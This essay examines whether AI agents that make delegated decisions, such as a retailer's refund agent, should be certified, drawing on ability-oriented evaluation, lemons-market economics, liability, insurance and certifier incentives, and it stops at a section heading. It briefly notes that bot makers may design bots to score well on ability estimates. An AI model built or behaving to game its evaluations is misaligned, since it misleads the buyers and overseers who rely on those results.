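# Certifying AI Assistants and Decision-Making Systems: Why Delegated Decisions Call for Measures of Ability, Teamwork and Reliability

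## What is delegated, and what a certificate would state

Organisations have let software make small decisions for decades, such as blocking a suspicious card payment, moving a message to the spam folder or sorting a letter by its postcode. Engineers built and tested each of these programs for one task, and the buyer used it for that task. By contrast, the user decides what an AI assistant is for, so the same assistant may summarise a contract and then answer a customer's complaint. AI assistants run on large language models, programs that have learned from huge quantities of text to respond to requests in ordinary language. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. An organisation delegates a decision when it lets an AI system make the decision, or prepare it so fully that a person only approves it.

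Certification is a statement by a body independent of the seller that a system or organisation meets a specified standard. Buyers already rely on such statements for the fire safety of electrical goods and the energy use of fridges. Whether delegated decisions also call for certification depends a good deal on what a certifier could measure.

An online retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month. Its staff now read each message, look up the order, compare the case with the returns policy, and then pay, refuse or ask the customer for more evidence. The retailer is considering an agent that would do all of this, with access to the order database, the customer mailbox and the payment system. A vendor sells the agent and supplies the results of its own tests. The underlying language model comes from another company, and nobody at the retailer can inspect it. Many requests are routine, such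 as when the parcel never left the warehouse. Others depend on a blurred photograph or on conflicting accounts from the customer and the courier. The agent could pay a refund that the retailer does not owe or refuse one that it does. A separate program screens customers for fraud and passes notes to the agent, and a small team of employees would take over the cases that the agent hands on.

The retailer is imaginary, but real firms have tried versions of this. *When AI Decides* (Fang, Yuan and Zhang) reports a field experiment with nearly one million customers of a large e-commerce platform. Some customers received an AI-generated offer of a partial refund and could keep the goods, while the others had to return the goods for a full refund. The platform paid out more in refunds but spent less on processing and was better off overall, although customers with the AI offers showed signs of strategic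 behaviour. *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes how the shopping site Taobao delegated far less to its customer-service agent. A language model sorted the incoming chats, fewer than one in ten went to the AI, and human staff supervised those chats.

### Scores on fixed tasks, and abilities

The vendor's test result will probably be a percentage: so many test requests, so many correct decisions. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist with posts in Valencia and Cambridge, has worked on measuring machine intelligence since the late 1990s, and in *AI Evaluation* (2016) he wrote this usual kind of score as a weighted average. In simpler notation than his, for a test of n problems:

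$$\text{score} = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Here r₁ is the system's expected result on the first problem, and w₁ is the weight of that problem in the total. We use the expected result because the same system may do better or worse on another try. The weights add up to 1. To test a postcode reader, the tester can draw envelopes from the same post that the machine will later sort, so the weights in the test and in use are nearly equal. But nobody knows in advance which problems a general assistant will be given, or what their weights will be.

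In an interview with Barbara Steffen, *Let's Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo*, Hernández-Orallo uses addition as an example. Suppose a system adds numbers correctly up to five digits and fails on anything longer. It scores 95% on a test with nineteen short sums for every long one, but only 50% for a customer whose sums are half short and half long (these percentages are made up). Someone who knew only the five-digit limit could have predicted both results, and could do the same for any new mix of sums. That limit is what Hernández-Orallo means by a capability, or ability. He concedes that the number of digits is only a rough guide to difficulty, because 11111 plus 22222 involves no carrying and is easy despite its length.

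He therefore distinguishes two ways of testing. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does the task it was built for, and he thinks it is right for specialised systems in engineering or medicine. Ability-oriented evaluation measures properties such as reasoning or inductive learning, which a system needs to cope with tasks it has never seen. He lists assistants among the systems for which task-oriented evaluation is not appropriate. He defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual perform well across a range of information-processing tasks. Having the ability may not be enough to do a particular task well. Driving, for example, takes spatial ability and much else.

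Abilities cannot be observed directly. A tester can see whether an agent paid the right refund, but has to infer its reasoning ability from tasks that seem to require it, and those tasks can be badly chosen. Hernández-Orallo recounts how Sanghi and Dowe, in 2003, wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that averaged about 96 over twelve IQ tests, close to the human average. They had programmed it for kinds of question they had seen beforehand, and they said it was not intelligent. The tests had worked tolerably well for people because people who can do those puzzles can usually do other things too, which may not be true of a machine. In 2016 Hernández-Orallo still described ability-oriented evaluation as at an early stage. His later chapter for the OECD, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, sets out fourteen abilities to test for, and newer scales rate how much of each ability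 a task demands.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) goes further and doubts that testing behaviour can ever be sufficient. In its example of the driving test, an examiner who passes a human learner assumes the learner has the cognitive properties that human drivers normally have, but no amount of watching an artificial agent drive will establish that the agent has them. The paper argues that judging whether an agent's decisions are rational or consistent requires knowing what the agent knows, which is very hard to find out with current systems. This seems right about the current driving test, which is short and was never meant for machines. It is less clear that the argument rules out behavioural testing altogether, because the retailer doesn't need a theory of what its agent knows if somebody can predict fairly accurately which requests the agent will get wrong.

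A newer kind of product is even harder to test. *The second half of harness design* (2026) describes a move from agents, which act when a person brings them a task, to standing "Bots" that carry unfinished work and working relationships from one session to the next. Its proposed tests include interrupting a Bot to check that it resumes the earlier work correctly, and changing a collaborator's needs halfway through. A Bot's behavior in its sixth month may depend on history it accumulated after testing. The paper predicts that one-off tasks with a clear goal and end will remain agent work, and a refund request appears to be such a task.

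### Where the idea of certifying machines came from

The proposal to certify machines for their mental abilities predates today's agents by more than a decade. It appears in Insa Cabrera's *Una arquitectura para la evaluación de sistemas inteligentes* (2010), a final-year student project at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, supervised by Hernández-Orallo. Insa Cabrera starts from how psychological tests are used with people. Schools use them to help pupils learn, employers to select staff, and therapists to treat learning problems. He 

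then gives each use a counterpart for machines, and the counterpart of selecting staff is accrediting or certifying what a system can do.

His example is a mixed team of people and programs that has to build a website on a specialised topic. Every member, human or machine, would have to certify some basic skill in reasoning and learning before joining. He also expected people to let software agents negotiate and make agreements for them, and to want a way to keep the stupid ones out. The only such mechanism in 2010 was the CAPTCHA, the distorted-letter puzzle that websites use to tell people from bots, which measures one very narrow skill. The project therefore aimed at a test that would work for any kind of subject and that the examiner could stop at any moment, giving a rough estimate after a short run and a better one after a long run. An examiner could spend more time where a mistake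 would be more serious.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, pointed out that agents whose intelligence was completely unknown were already turning up in online working groups and membership procedures. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles*, suggested that estimates of ability could help someone choose people and bots for a mixed team and divide the tasks among them. He also saw that once anybody relies on the estimates, bot makers have a reason to design their bots to get good ones. The same difficulty applies to certificates.

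In the abstract of a talk, *Measuring (machine) intelligence universally*, Hernández-Orallo then moved from teams to whole organisations. He expected organisations to consist of people, machines and machine-enhanced people with very diverse capabilities, and argued that somebody would have to evaluate their behaviour, potential and even personality for organisations to be more "predictable and governable". This is a conjecture, and the abstract gives no example of an organisation that became easier to govern because someone had measured its machines. A firm might know exactly how able each of its agents is and still not foresee what they will do together. Even for humans, the use of mental tests to select staff is still strongly contested as potentially discriminatory, as Hernández-Orallo's book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) acknowledges.

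### What the retailer needs to know

The Valencia project imagined something like an entrance exam in basic reasoning. A retailer in 2026 has little doubt that its agent can reason at that level. It has more specific questions, including how complicated a refund case can become before the agent's decisions stop being dependable. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes this kind of ability from generality, the range of different things a system can do at all. An assistant may handle many kinds of requests without handling any of them in depth.

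A certificate would state how the agent works with people and other systems. The agent might treat every note from the fraud program as proven, or hand over so many cases that the employees approve them unread. How it works with others depends partly on its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave when it could act otherwise. An agent that can check a courier's record may still tend to skip the check and pay.

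Reliability is the degree to which a system behaves consistently, withstands disturbances, fails predictably and keeps the harm of its failures small. Of two agents that make equally many mistakes, one can be much more useful to the retailer because of how it fails. If an agent errs almost only on photographs of damaged goods, employees can take those cases and leave it the rest. They can't divide the work this way with an agent that might err on any request and decides the same request differently on a second try.

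In the interview with Steffen, Hernández-Orallo says that a person can trust a machine only if they can anticipate where its output will be valid and where it will not. He would rather have people trust machines too little than too much. He also argues that users cannot work all this out for themselves, because a user who could always tell when the system was right would often have to know more than the system, and would then have little use for it. The argument is somewhat different for refunds, because an experienced clerk can check any single decision, but having clerks check all 10,000 would save the retailer little work.

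### Evaluation, audit and certification

Evaluation here means any systematic measurement of what an AI system does, whoever carries it out. The vendor's own test and the retailer's trial of the system on last month's requests are both evaluations. An audit is narrower. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines it as gathering information about an object and judging objectively how far it fulfils requirements set beforehand. The auditor is the person or firm that does this. Certification is the last step, in which an independent body reviews the results, decides that the object has met the requirements, and issues a statement confirming it.

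Who makes the statement matters as much as its content. ISO/IEC calls a supplier's own statement a declaration and reserves "certification" for a third party, which is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user. A consultant who tests the agent on the vendor's behalf and under the vendor's control is still doing first-party work. The retailer's own trial is second-party work, because the retailer has a user's interest in the result. Certifiers can themselves be accredited, which means that an authoritative body attests that they are competent and impartial.

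A useful certificate for the refund agent would have to be quite specific. It might state that, in tests, a named version of the agent with a named set of tools decided certain kinds of refund request under a written policy with no more than a stated rate of error. It might also name the laboratory that ran the tests and give the month. ISO/IEC calls the range covered the scope of the attestation, and the retailer would bear the risk for requests in a language outside that scope. The statement is not by itself a legal guarantee. The certifier can repeat its checks, which is called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the statement if the agent no longer meets the requirements.

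Repeat checks are nearly essential for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, warns that a one-time assessment can quickly go out of date as developers change the models and put them to new uses. The proposal does not cover firms that only deploy other companies' models, which on the facts above include the retailer and perhaps its vendor. But it adds that an audit of such a firm would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. The retailer's certificate would then depend on access that only the model's developer can grant.

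In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) describe two ways a certificate can mislead. It may be false because the auditor relied on the applicant's paperwork and certified an agent that does not meet the standard, which they call a decoupling of symbol and substance. Or it may be true but irrelevant to the goal, which they call a decoupling of means and ends. For example, a certifier might correctly confirm that the refund agent logs every decision, even though the logs do nothing to prevent wrong refunds.

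Cihon and colleagues also distinguish between certificates for systems, organisations and people. A certificate for the system covers the agent itself. A certificate for the organisation covers how the vendor or the retailer manages its AI, and UKAS, the British accreditation service, now accredits issuers of such management-system certificates. A certificate for a person covers what that person knows. Finland's public course *Elements of AI*, for example, gave one to anybody who completed at least 90% of the exercises and scored 50% or more on those attempted. Cihon and colleagues' 2021 ratings, which are their own judgements, put certificates for organisations high on accuracy because auditors have established methods for them, and certificates for individuals low because knowledge in this field dates quickly. Even a perfectly accurate certificate for the vendor's management, or for the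 employee who supervises the agent, would not give the retailer an error rate for the agent.

That gap matters because most organisations buy AI rather than build it, as the trade association techUK notes in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, so the time of purchase is one of their few chances to set requirements. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered certifying the professionals who check AI, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms they work for. It chose to begin with the professionals and did not cover certifying AI products. It explained that technical standards for AI were still developing, so it was unclear which standards the systems should meet.

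## Economic theory: why hidden quality creates demand for certificates

The vendor of the refund agent knows much more about the agent's failures than the retailer does. The vendor has run the agent on many more cases, hears other customers' complaints, and chose which test results to show. Economists have a standard account of markets in which sellers know the quality of the goods and buyers don't, and most of the theoretical case for certificates is based on it.

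### How bad agents drive out good ones

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, illustrated the problem using the market for used cars, where a "lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Someone who has owned a car for a while has a good idea whether it is a lemon, but a buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price reflects the average car on offer and is less than a good car is worth, so owners of good cars tend to keep them. The average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of middling cars stop selling too.

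In Akerlof's main example, trade stops altogether. The quality of the cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and one and a half times x to a buyer, so both could gain from the sale of any car. But at a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A car of that quality is worth 3/2 × p/2, or three quarters of p, to a buyer, so buyers refuse whatever the price.

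A bad refund agent can be worse than a lemon, because it can leave the retailer worse off than having no agent at all. Suppose that each right decision saves the retailer 4 euros of staff time and each wrong one costs it 100 euros in mistaken payments, complaints and lost customers. (These figures and those that follow are invented.) If the agent fails at a rate f, then on average

$$\text{gain per decision} = 4(1-f) - 100f = 4 - 104f$$

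The gain is zero when f is 4/104, or about 3.8%, so even an agent that is right 95% of the time would lose the retailer an average of 1.20 euros per request.

Now suppose that half the agents on sale fail 1% of the time and half fail 8% of the time, and the retailer can't tell which are which. A good agent would earn the retailer 2.96 euros a decision, and a bad one would lose it 4.32 euros. A retailer that picked at random would lose 0.68 euros a decision on average, so it should keep its clerks, even though half the agents would have made it money.

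An imperfect test can be enough to make the trade worthwhile. Suppose good agents pass it 95% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time. Of 100 good and 100 bad agents, 95 good and 20 bad ones get the certificate, so about 83% of certified agents are good. Their average failure rate is 2.2%, which is below the break-even point.

| What the retailer knows | Average failure rate | Gain per decision | Gain on 10,000 requests |
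|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5% | −0.68 euros | −6,800 euros |
| The agent passed the imperfect test | 2.2% | 1.69 euros | 16,900 euros |
| The agent is good | 1% | 2.96 euros | 29,600 euros |

The test could be much worse and still help, because a certified agent would be worth having until bad agents passed about 65% of the time.

Suppose a good agent costs its vendor 1 euro per decision to develop and run, and a bad one costs almost nothing. Even if 70% of agents were good, a retailer who couldn't tell them apart would pay at most 0.78 euros per decision. The good vendors would leave the market, and the retailer would then be right to expect a bad agent. Good vendors can't solve this by advertising their low failure rates, because bad vendors can make the same claim. Even when only half the agents are good, a good vendor with the certificate can charge up to 1.69 euros, which covers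 its costs. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on a market with this structure, in which one in three bad AI systems also carried the badge for high accuracy.

How much trade a real market loses is less clear than Akerlof's example suggests. Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026), in *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, study a seller who names a price and a buyer who accepts or refuses it and may read it as a hint about quality. In one of their examples, the item has quality 1 or 2 with equal chances, and the two sides still realise two thirds of the possible gains from trade. In another, the seller receives a rare warning when quality is very low. If buyers suspect that anyone willing to sell has had the warning, only warned sellers can trade, which confirms the suspicion. When the warning comes one time in ten, the paper's formulas imply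 that this outcome realises less than 1% of the possible gains. But the same example has other outcomes in which a fair share of the trade continues, so the loss depends heavily on what buyers believe.

### Which qualities stay hidden

Cihon and colleagues apply the argument to AI, where they consider the knowledge gap acute because the systems are complex and opaque and most users lack the data and expertise to understand them. They think certification is especially useful for two kinds of property. "Credence attributes" can be detected only as trends over many observations, or at great expense. Bias is one example, since a single refused refund does not show that an agent refuses some groups of customers more often than others. "Potemkin attributes", such as how extensively the developer tested the system, cannot be seen from outside at all.

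The failure rate of a refund agent is a credence attribute, meaning that buyers may be unable to judge it even after using the agent. A retailer with 10,000 requests a month could estimate the rate itself, but a shop with thirty could not, and neither can see how the vendor tested the agent. So the need for a certificate probably varies a lot between buyers of the same agent.

Cihon and colleagues also expect certification to change what sellers do, because sellers can get credit for higher standards. For this to work, failing the assessment has to hurt the applicant's reputation or sales, and the assessment can't be so burdensome that good applicants stay away.

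### A certificate as a ceiling on risk

The calculation above took the quality of the agents as given. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) let an agent's provider invest in improving it, and they use the certificate for a different purpose, to determine where the agent may work. Their model has a user with an account on a platform, the provider of an agent that the user wants to let into the account, and the platform itself. In our example, the retailer would be the platform, and customers' agents would file refund claims with it. The user, the provider and the platform all invest before they bargain over the gains, and they cannot settle these investments by contract.

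If the platform may refuse any agent it likes, the user and the provider have to fear a refusal after they have spent their money, and they spend too little. If the user may bring in any agent, this fear goes away. But the provider bears only part of the harm its agent does to others, so it still does too little about safety. Under the third regime, which Zhang and Xu call Certified Delegation, the platform must admit an agent whose expected risk is below a published ceiling and may refuse any other. Risk falls as the provider invests more:

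$$K(i) = \frac{\rho_0}{1 + \rho_1 i}$$

Here i is the provider's investment, ρ₀ is the risk with no investment, and ρ₁ is how effectively investment reduces it. A ceiling on K therefore sets a minimum investment. Zhang and Xu set ρ₀ at 0.15 and ρ₁ at 2, and find that the best ceiling is about 0.03. The provider must invest 1.96 units to meet it, compared with about 1 unit when either the platform or the user decides. Welfare is 19.5% lower than in an ideal outcome when the platform decides, 17.5% lower when the user decides and 9.5% lower with certification.

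Zhang and Xu chose these values to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any market. Certification outperforms both alternatives only if the ceiling lies between 0.022 and 0.047, about 17% of the range they tried. A laxer ceiling does little to reduce risk, and a stricter one costs too much to meet. Even the best ceiling requires more investment than the provider would choose to make for the sake of access, so it might take subsidies or lower fees to get anyone certified. In their version for online commerce, scaled to a market worth $50 billion a year, $3.73 billion of the gain comes from more productive investment and only $0.05 billion from lower risk. So the certificate in this model is valuable mostly because it guarantees access, and the result lends little support to the idea that certificates pay for themselves by preventing harm.

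The model also allows for a certifier that measures risk with some error. To be more confident in its verdicts, the certifier must in effect lower the ceiling, so more safe agents will fail. Zhang and Xu therefore want appeals for agents that fail wrongly and continued monitoring of those that pass.

They also recommend that certificates be specific to a task, so that an agent certified to compare products isn't automatically allowed to pay for them. They don't derive this policy proposal from the model, but the break-even calculation supports it fairly well. If sorting a message correctly saves half a euro and missorting it costs 2 euros, the retailer can tolerate a failure rate of up to 20%. An agent that fails 8% of the time should therefore be certified to sort the mail, but not to make payments.

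### Warranties and liability

Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the effects of hidden quality, including licences, diplomas and guarantees. The most obvious is the guarantee, which moves the risk from the buyer to the seller.

In theory, a full guarantee works better than the imperfect test. Suppose the vendor refunds the retailer 100 euros for every wrong decision. The vendor of a good agent then pays out an average of 1 euro per decision, and the vendor of a bad one 8 euros. The retailer would pay at most about 4 euros per decision for any agent, so the bad vendor cannot cover its claims and withdraws. Only good agents remain, and the retailer and vendor share the full 2.96 euros without any testing. A vendor that knows its agent is good should be glad to offer such terms.

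But the guarantee works only if it pays out. The retailer must notice the wrong decision and show that the agent caused it, rather than a clerk or a bad photograph, and the vendor must still be solvent. In the model in the 2026 paper *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, a firm that deploys AI recovers only a fraction of its loss, and only when there is evidence to support a claim. Suppose the retailer gets back 30 euros of every 100. The bad vendor now pays out 2.40 euros a decision, while a retailer that mistook its agent for a good one would pay up to 3.26, so selling bad agents is profitable again. However, a retailer that is sure of full compensation has less reason to supply clear photographs or check odd cases.

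Liability law can substitute for a guarantee where there is no contract, for example when a customer is wrongly accused of fraud. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from the economic principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties could each reduce it, all of them should bear some liability. The paper finds current rules badly suited to agents. It is difficult to hold the provider of a defective model liable under product liability law, and contracts between the provider and the deploying firm don't help the person harmed. The employee who approves the last step may be liable even though the designer of the faulty memory component is not.

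A certificate is therefore least necessary when errors are easy to see and trace, and the vendor can afford to pay for the harm they cause. Where a lack of evidence would make claims hard to prove, certification and liability may both be necessary, because a certifier could check that the agent keeps the records that a claim would depend on.

### Insurance

An insurer could cover the losses for a premium. If it charged each agent its own expected loss, the premium would be 1 euro per decision for a good agent and 8 euros for a bad one. A retailer could then infer an agent's quality from its premium, and a certificate would add no information.

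The insurer has to find out the failure rate first, however, and Akerlof pointed out that insurance has its own lemons problem. His example was Americans over 65, who had great difficulty buying medical insurance at any price. As premiums rise, the people who still want cover are increasingly those who know they will need it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that insurance will become part of the AI product, but warns that traditional insurers are "structurally blind" without data from the running model. So the insurer may have to test the agent, and some insurers already tie cover to a standard. A certificate is then still needed, but its reader is now an insurer with money at stake.

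*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that insurance settles who pays but also encourages carelessness unless liability is tied to verification. According to Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurers reduce harm on balance only if their monitoring, pricing and conditions of cover prevent more harm than the cover causes. Trout sees much less potential for this with small risks and accidents involving a firm's own products, where customers and courts already discipline the seller, than with catastrophes that would exceed what the firm could pay. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in the subject, which makes the modest verdict on small risks more believable. Refund errors are small risks of this sort, so insurance would spread their cost but probably wouldn't do much to improve the agents.

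### Reputation, trials and adjustable authority

Akerlof argued that a brand name lets buyers retaliate by not buying again. He observed that American chain restaurants are most often found along highways between cities, where few customers are local. People who know the area can usually find something they like better. A well-known vendor with many repeat customers and quick feedback has a lot to lose from selling a bad agent, so its name may be as useful to buyers as a certificate. The name protects buyers much less when the vendor is new, when it replaces the model under a familiar name, or when customers never discover the errors.

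For a retailer of this size, the best alternative to a certificate is a trial. The clerks would check the agent's first 100 decisions before any took effect, and the retailer would reject the agent if they found four or more errors. A good agent would pass about 98% of the time and a bad one about 4% of the time, which is far better than the certificate in the example. The trial also uses the retailer's own requests, and it would take the clerks little more time than handling those requests themselves.

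Trials work so well here because an 8% error rate is high and an experienced clerk can recognise an error. If a good agent made one disastrous mistake in 100,000 decisions and a bad agent one in 10,000, the clerks would have to check tens of thousands of decisions to tell them apart. In hiring or lending, it may take years to learn whether a decision was right. An agent can also change after the trial. If a thousand small shops each run their own trial, they repeat work that one laboratory could do once.

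Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, turns the monitored trial into a permanent arrangement and explicitly contrasts it with a one-time certification. The organisation blends the AI system's recommendation with that of an independently validated reference process:

$$\text{decision} = \alpha \times \text{AI recommendation} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{reference recommendation}$$

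The weight α is the AI system's authority and lies between 0 and 1. As evidence comes in, Bayes' rule updates the organisation's beliefs about conditions it can't observe directly, such as the state of a market. A separate record tracks how reliable the AI has been. The policy then chooses α to maximise expected long-run value, less penalties for risk, for departing from the reference process and for the cost of intervening. One penalty grows with the AI system's authority multiplied by a quantity that Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

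$$\text{Belief-at-Risk} = H(1+D)C$$

H measures how uncertain the current belief is, D measures how sharply it has just shifted, and C is the expected loss under that belief. Authority shrinks as this number rises. An AI system cannot gain authority just by stating high confidence, because stated confidence affects α only if it changes one of the other inputs.

Dixon compared this adaptive policy with five simpler ones. One gave the AI a fixed share of authority, another relied on its stated confidence, and a third relied only on its past reliability. A fourth, Bayesian shrinkage, pulled decisions strongly back towards the reference process. The last imitated SR 11-7, American bank supervisors' guidance on model risk. All six received the same information in simulated financial markets, with 100 runs for each of four kinds of AI. The adaptive policy scored highest when the AI was unstable,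 improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, Bayesian shrinkage scored slightly higher, at −0.0016 against −0.0022.

The score was Dixon's own measure of good governance, which penalises much the same things that the adaptive policy is designed to avoid, so part of the policy's lead came from how the score was defined. On investment performance alone, its average rank only equalled that of the rule based on stated confidence. In a separate set of 500 simulations per scenario, the adaptive policy earned 5.6% a year with an AI that broke down, while the AI alone lost 2.5%. When the AI turned out to be excellent, the policy's caution reduced the annual return to 6.1%, compared with 8.9% for the AI alone.

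The approach assumes a sound fallback, frequent feedback and decisions that can be blended. An investor can follow 40% of a recommendation, but the retailer would have to do something like give the agent 40% of the requests. If these conditions hold, the retailer doesn't need a certificate to keep the agent's authority at the right level. A certificate could still help at the start, when the retailer has to choose an initial α without any evidence of its own.

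### What the certifier gains

The market argument assumed an honest certifier with a known error rate. Akerlof warned that institutions that counteract the effects of hidden quality tend to concentrate power. Later economists asked how a profit-maximising certifier would behave.

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, showed that, in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard. It can still keep a large share of the gains from trade, because buyers suspect that uncertified products are poor and sellers will therefore pay a lot for a certificate, however little it reveals. A monopolist certifying refund agents might therefore set the standard near the break-even failure rate of 3.8%. An agent that fails 3.7% of the time and earns the retailer 15 cents a decision would then get the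 same certificate as one that fails 0.1% of the time and earns 3.90 euros. The certificate would be useless to a firm whose errors cost 1,000 euros each, because its break-even rate is about 0.4%.

Other models also predict that certificates will tend to be crude, but they differ on how high the standard will be. In DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, sellers choose the test, and pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. A monopoly certifier in their model sets a higher standard than the sellers would choose and tests fewer products. They conclude that a social planner could improve matters, and even save on testing, by raising the standard. The prediction of crude certificates fits what voluntary certifiers do. *Coarse Grades* notes that Underwriters Laboratory, which tests products for safety, typically keeps exact results confidential, and that the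 voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard. The mandatory American EnergyGuide label gives the actual energy use.

In Lizzeri's model, the monopoly certifier faces sellers whose quality is already fixed. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when sellers choose how much quality to produce, the certifier has to reveal some information to give them a reason to invest. When sellers can also bribe the certifier, the paper finds that somewhat noisy disclosure can make honest certification more attractive to good producers and lead them to invest more than full disclosure would. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, by Albano and Lizzeri, likewise finds that a monopoly certifier gives noisy signals, which affect the quality sellers produce. Vague certificates therefore don't prove that a certifier is corrupt.

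It is harder to say whether competition between certifiers helps. Lizzeri finds that it can lead to full disclosure. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors competing for contracts from the companies they assess will slide into rubber-stamping, as it says financial auditors did before 2008. The two views are compatible if the difference is whether certifiers follow the rules they announce. In Lizzeri's model, they do, and they compete over what to reveal. Real certifiers may compete by being lenient, and buyers may not notice for some time. If a lenient certifier passed 80% of bad refund agents while retailers still believed it passed 20%, retailers would expect to earn 1.69 euros a decision but would actually lose 0.37 euros.

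*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that insurers or regulators could pay the auditors instead, since an insurer wants to know the true risk. It finds little evidence on how well this works and recommends no particular payment model. The theory suggests that a buyer should ask who paid for a certificate and what share of applicants failed. Field studies of auditors outside AI have tested some of these ideas directly.

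Even honest certificates can hurt some sellers. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show that certification can cause the market for uncertified goods to collapse, which may leave welfare quite low. Suppose 80 vendors sell good agents and 20 sell bad ones, and retailers find it worthwhile to buy without knowing which are good. If 60 of the good vendors get certified, 20 good vendors and 20 bad ones remain uncertified. Retailers then stop buying uncertified agents, and a good vendor too small to afford the test loses its customers.

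### How large the hidden differences are

The retailer's results depend on the assumption that good agents fail 1% of the time and bad ones 8%. If bad agents failed only 2% of the time, buying blind would earn 2.44 euros a decision, and the imperfect test would add just 34 cents. If bad agents failed 8% of the time but made up less than 40% of the market, buying blind would also be profitable, though a certificate could still add a fair amount. If even the best agents failed 5% of the time, no certificate could make delegation profitable, though an honest one would keep the retailer from trying it.

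Theory cannot show which of these cases applies. Economists have disagreed even about used cars, Akerlof's own example. George Hoffer and Michael Pratt, cited in a wiki article on *The Market for Lemons*, described the literature as divided on whether the used-car market is a lemons market.

The theory also assumes that the seller knows the quality. This is doubtful for a general assistant, which might fail on 1% of one retailer's requests and 8% of another's without the vendor knowing either figure in advance. If both sides are equally ignorant, good vendors have no special reason to leave the market, and in Akerlof's model trade continues at a price that reflects expected quality. But a retailer in the half-and-half market would still lose 0.68 euros a decision by buying without knowing the quality, and the vendor would have as much to learn from a test as the retailer.

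## Tests of cognitive ability: can they predict success at new tasks?

Psychologists use short tests to predict how well people will do at tasks the tests do not include. Certifiers of AI assistants need the same kind of prediction because they cannot test every request in advance.

### Why tests for people do not carry over

An obvious shortcut for measuring a machine's cognitive ability is to give it an intelligence test made for people. In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) describe their short program, which had an average IQ score of about 96. It searched each question for keywords such as "number" and "sequence", used them to select a likely question type, and applied a rule for that type. For a sequence, it checked whether the numbers rose by a fixed amount, doubled, or followed another familiar pattern.

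The program also had a lot of help from Sanghi and Dowe, who re-formatted most of the questions by hand. They had not yet programmed it to handle pictures, so on picture questions they gave it the score that guessing would earn on average. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, which would be an unusual spread for a person. It did best on tests heavy in mathematics and patterns and worst on tests of language and general knowledge.

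In 2011 Douglas Detterman, of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged AI researchers to submit their systems to IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that these tests leave out important abilities that almost all people have but a machine may lack. A test made up only of questions that machines still fail would mostly detect whether the test taker was human, as a CAPTCHA does, and testers would have to replace it year after year.

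It is also difficult to define how hard a question is for machines. A question is hard for people if few of them get it right, but there is no comparable population of machines, and a programmer can write a program that fails the easy questions and passes the hard ones. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore wanted to derive difficulty from the question itself. Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-test had done this for sequences, measuring a sequence's difficulty by roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates it. People's results on the C-test correlated strongly with their IQ scores, but Sanghi and Dowe's program scored slightly better than people did. A sound measure of difficulty therefore did not help much while all the questions were of one kind.

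### Abilities inferred from many models at once

Factor analysis, which psychologists have long used on people, is another way to find out what tests measure. The analyst collects the scores of many test takers on many tests and looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why certain scores rise and fall together. If models that do well at algebra also tend to do well at logic puzzles, one factor may explain both results.

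The method can only detect abilities in which the test takers differ. If every agent on the market can read an invoice and none can judge a blurred photograph, the analysis will find neither ability, although the retailer needs both. If some new agents can judge such photographs, a new factor may appear even though the old agents have not changed.

Published factor analyses of language models disagree. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić found a single general factor. The research group Epoch AI later found two. The ADeLe Team, whose researchers have built an alternative to factor analysis, thinks the results differ because the populations of models change and the sets of tests are too narrow.

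Other evidence suggests that the general factor is more stable than this. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports that analysts found no outliers when they repeatedly set aside a fifth of the models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) measures the angle by which the general factor turns when new models are added to the sample. With four benchmarks, it never turned more than 0.57 degrees. With a fifth benchmark of difficult science questions, adding a single model, DeepSeek V3, turned it by 6.4 degrees.

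A turn of 6.4 degrees is still small, so the general factor seems fairly robust. The choice of benchmarks may matter more, since the four-benchmark analysis did not show the shift. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether language models form a "population" in the sense that statistics requires, given how quickly they change and how selectively developers report their scores. But even a perfectly stable general factor would only help the retailer choose the agent that is better on average, not predict which refund requests that agent will get wrong.

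### Rating tasks by what they demand

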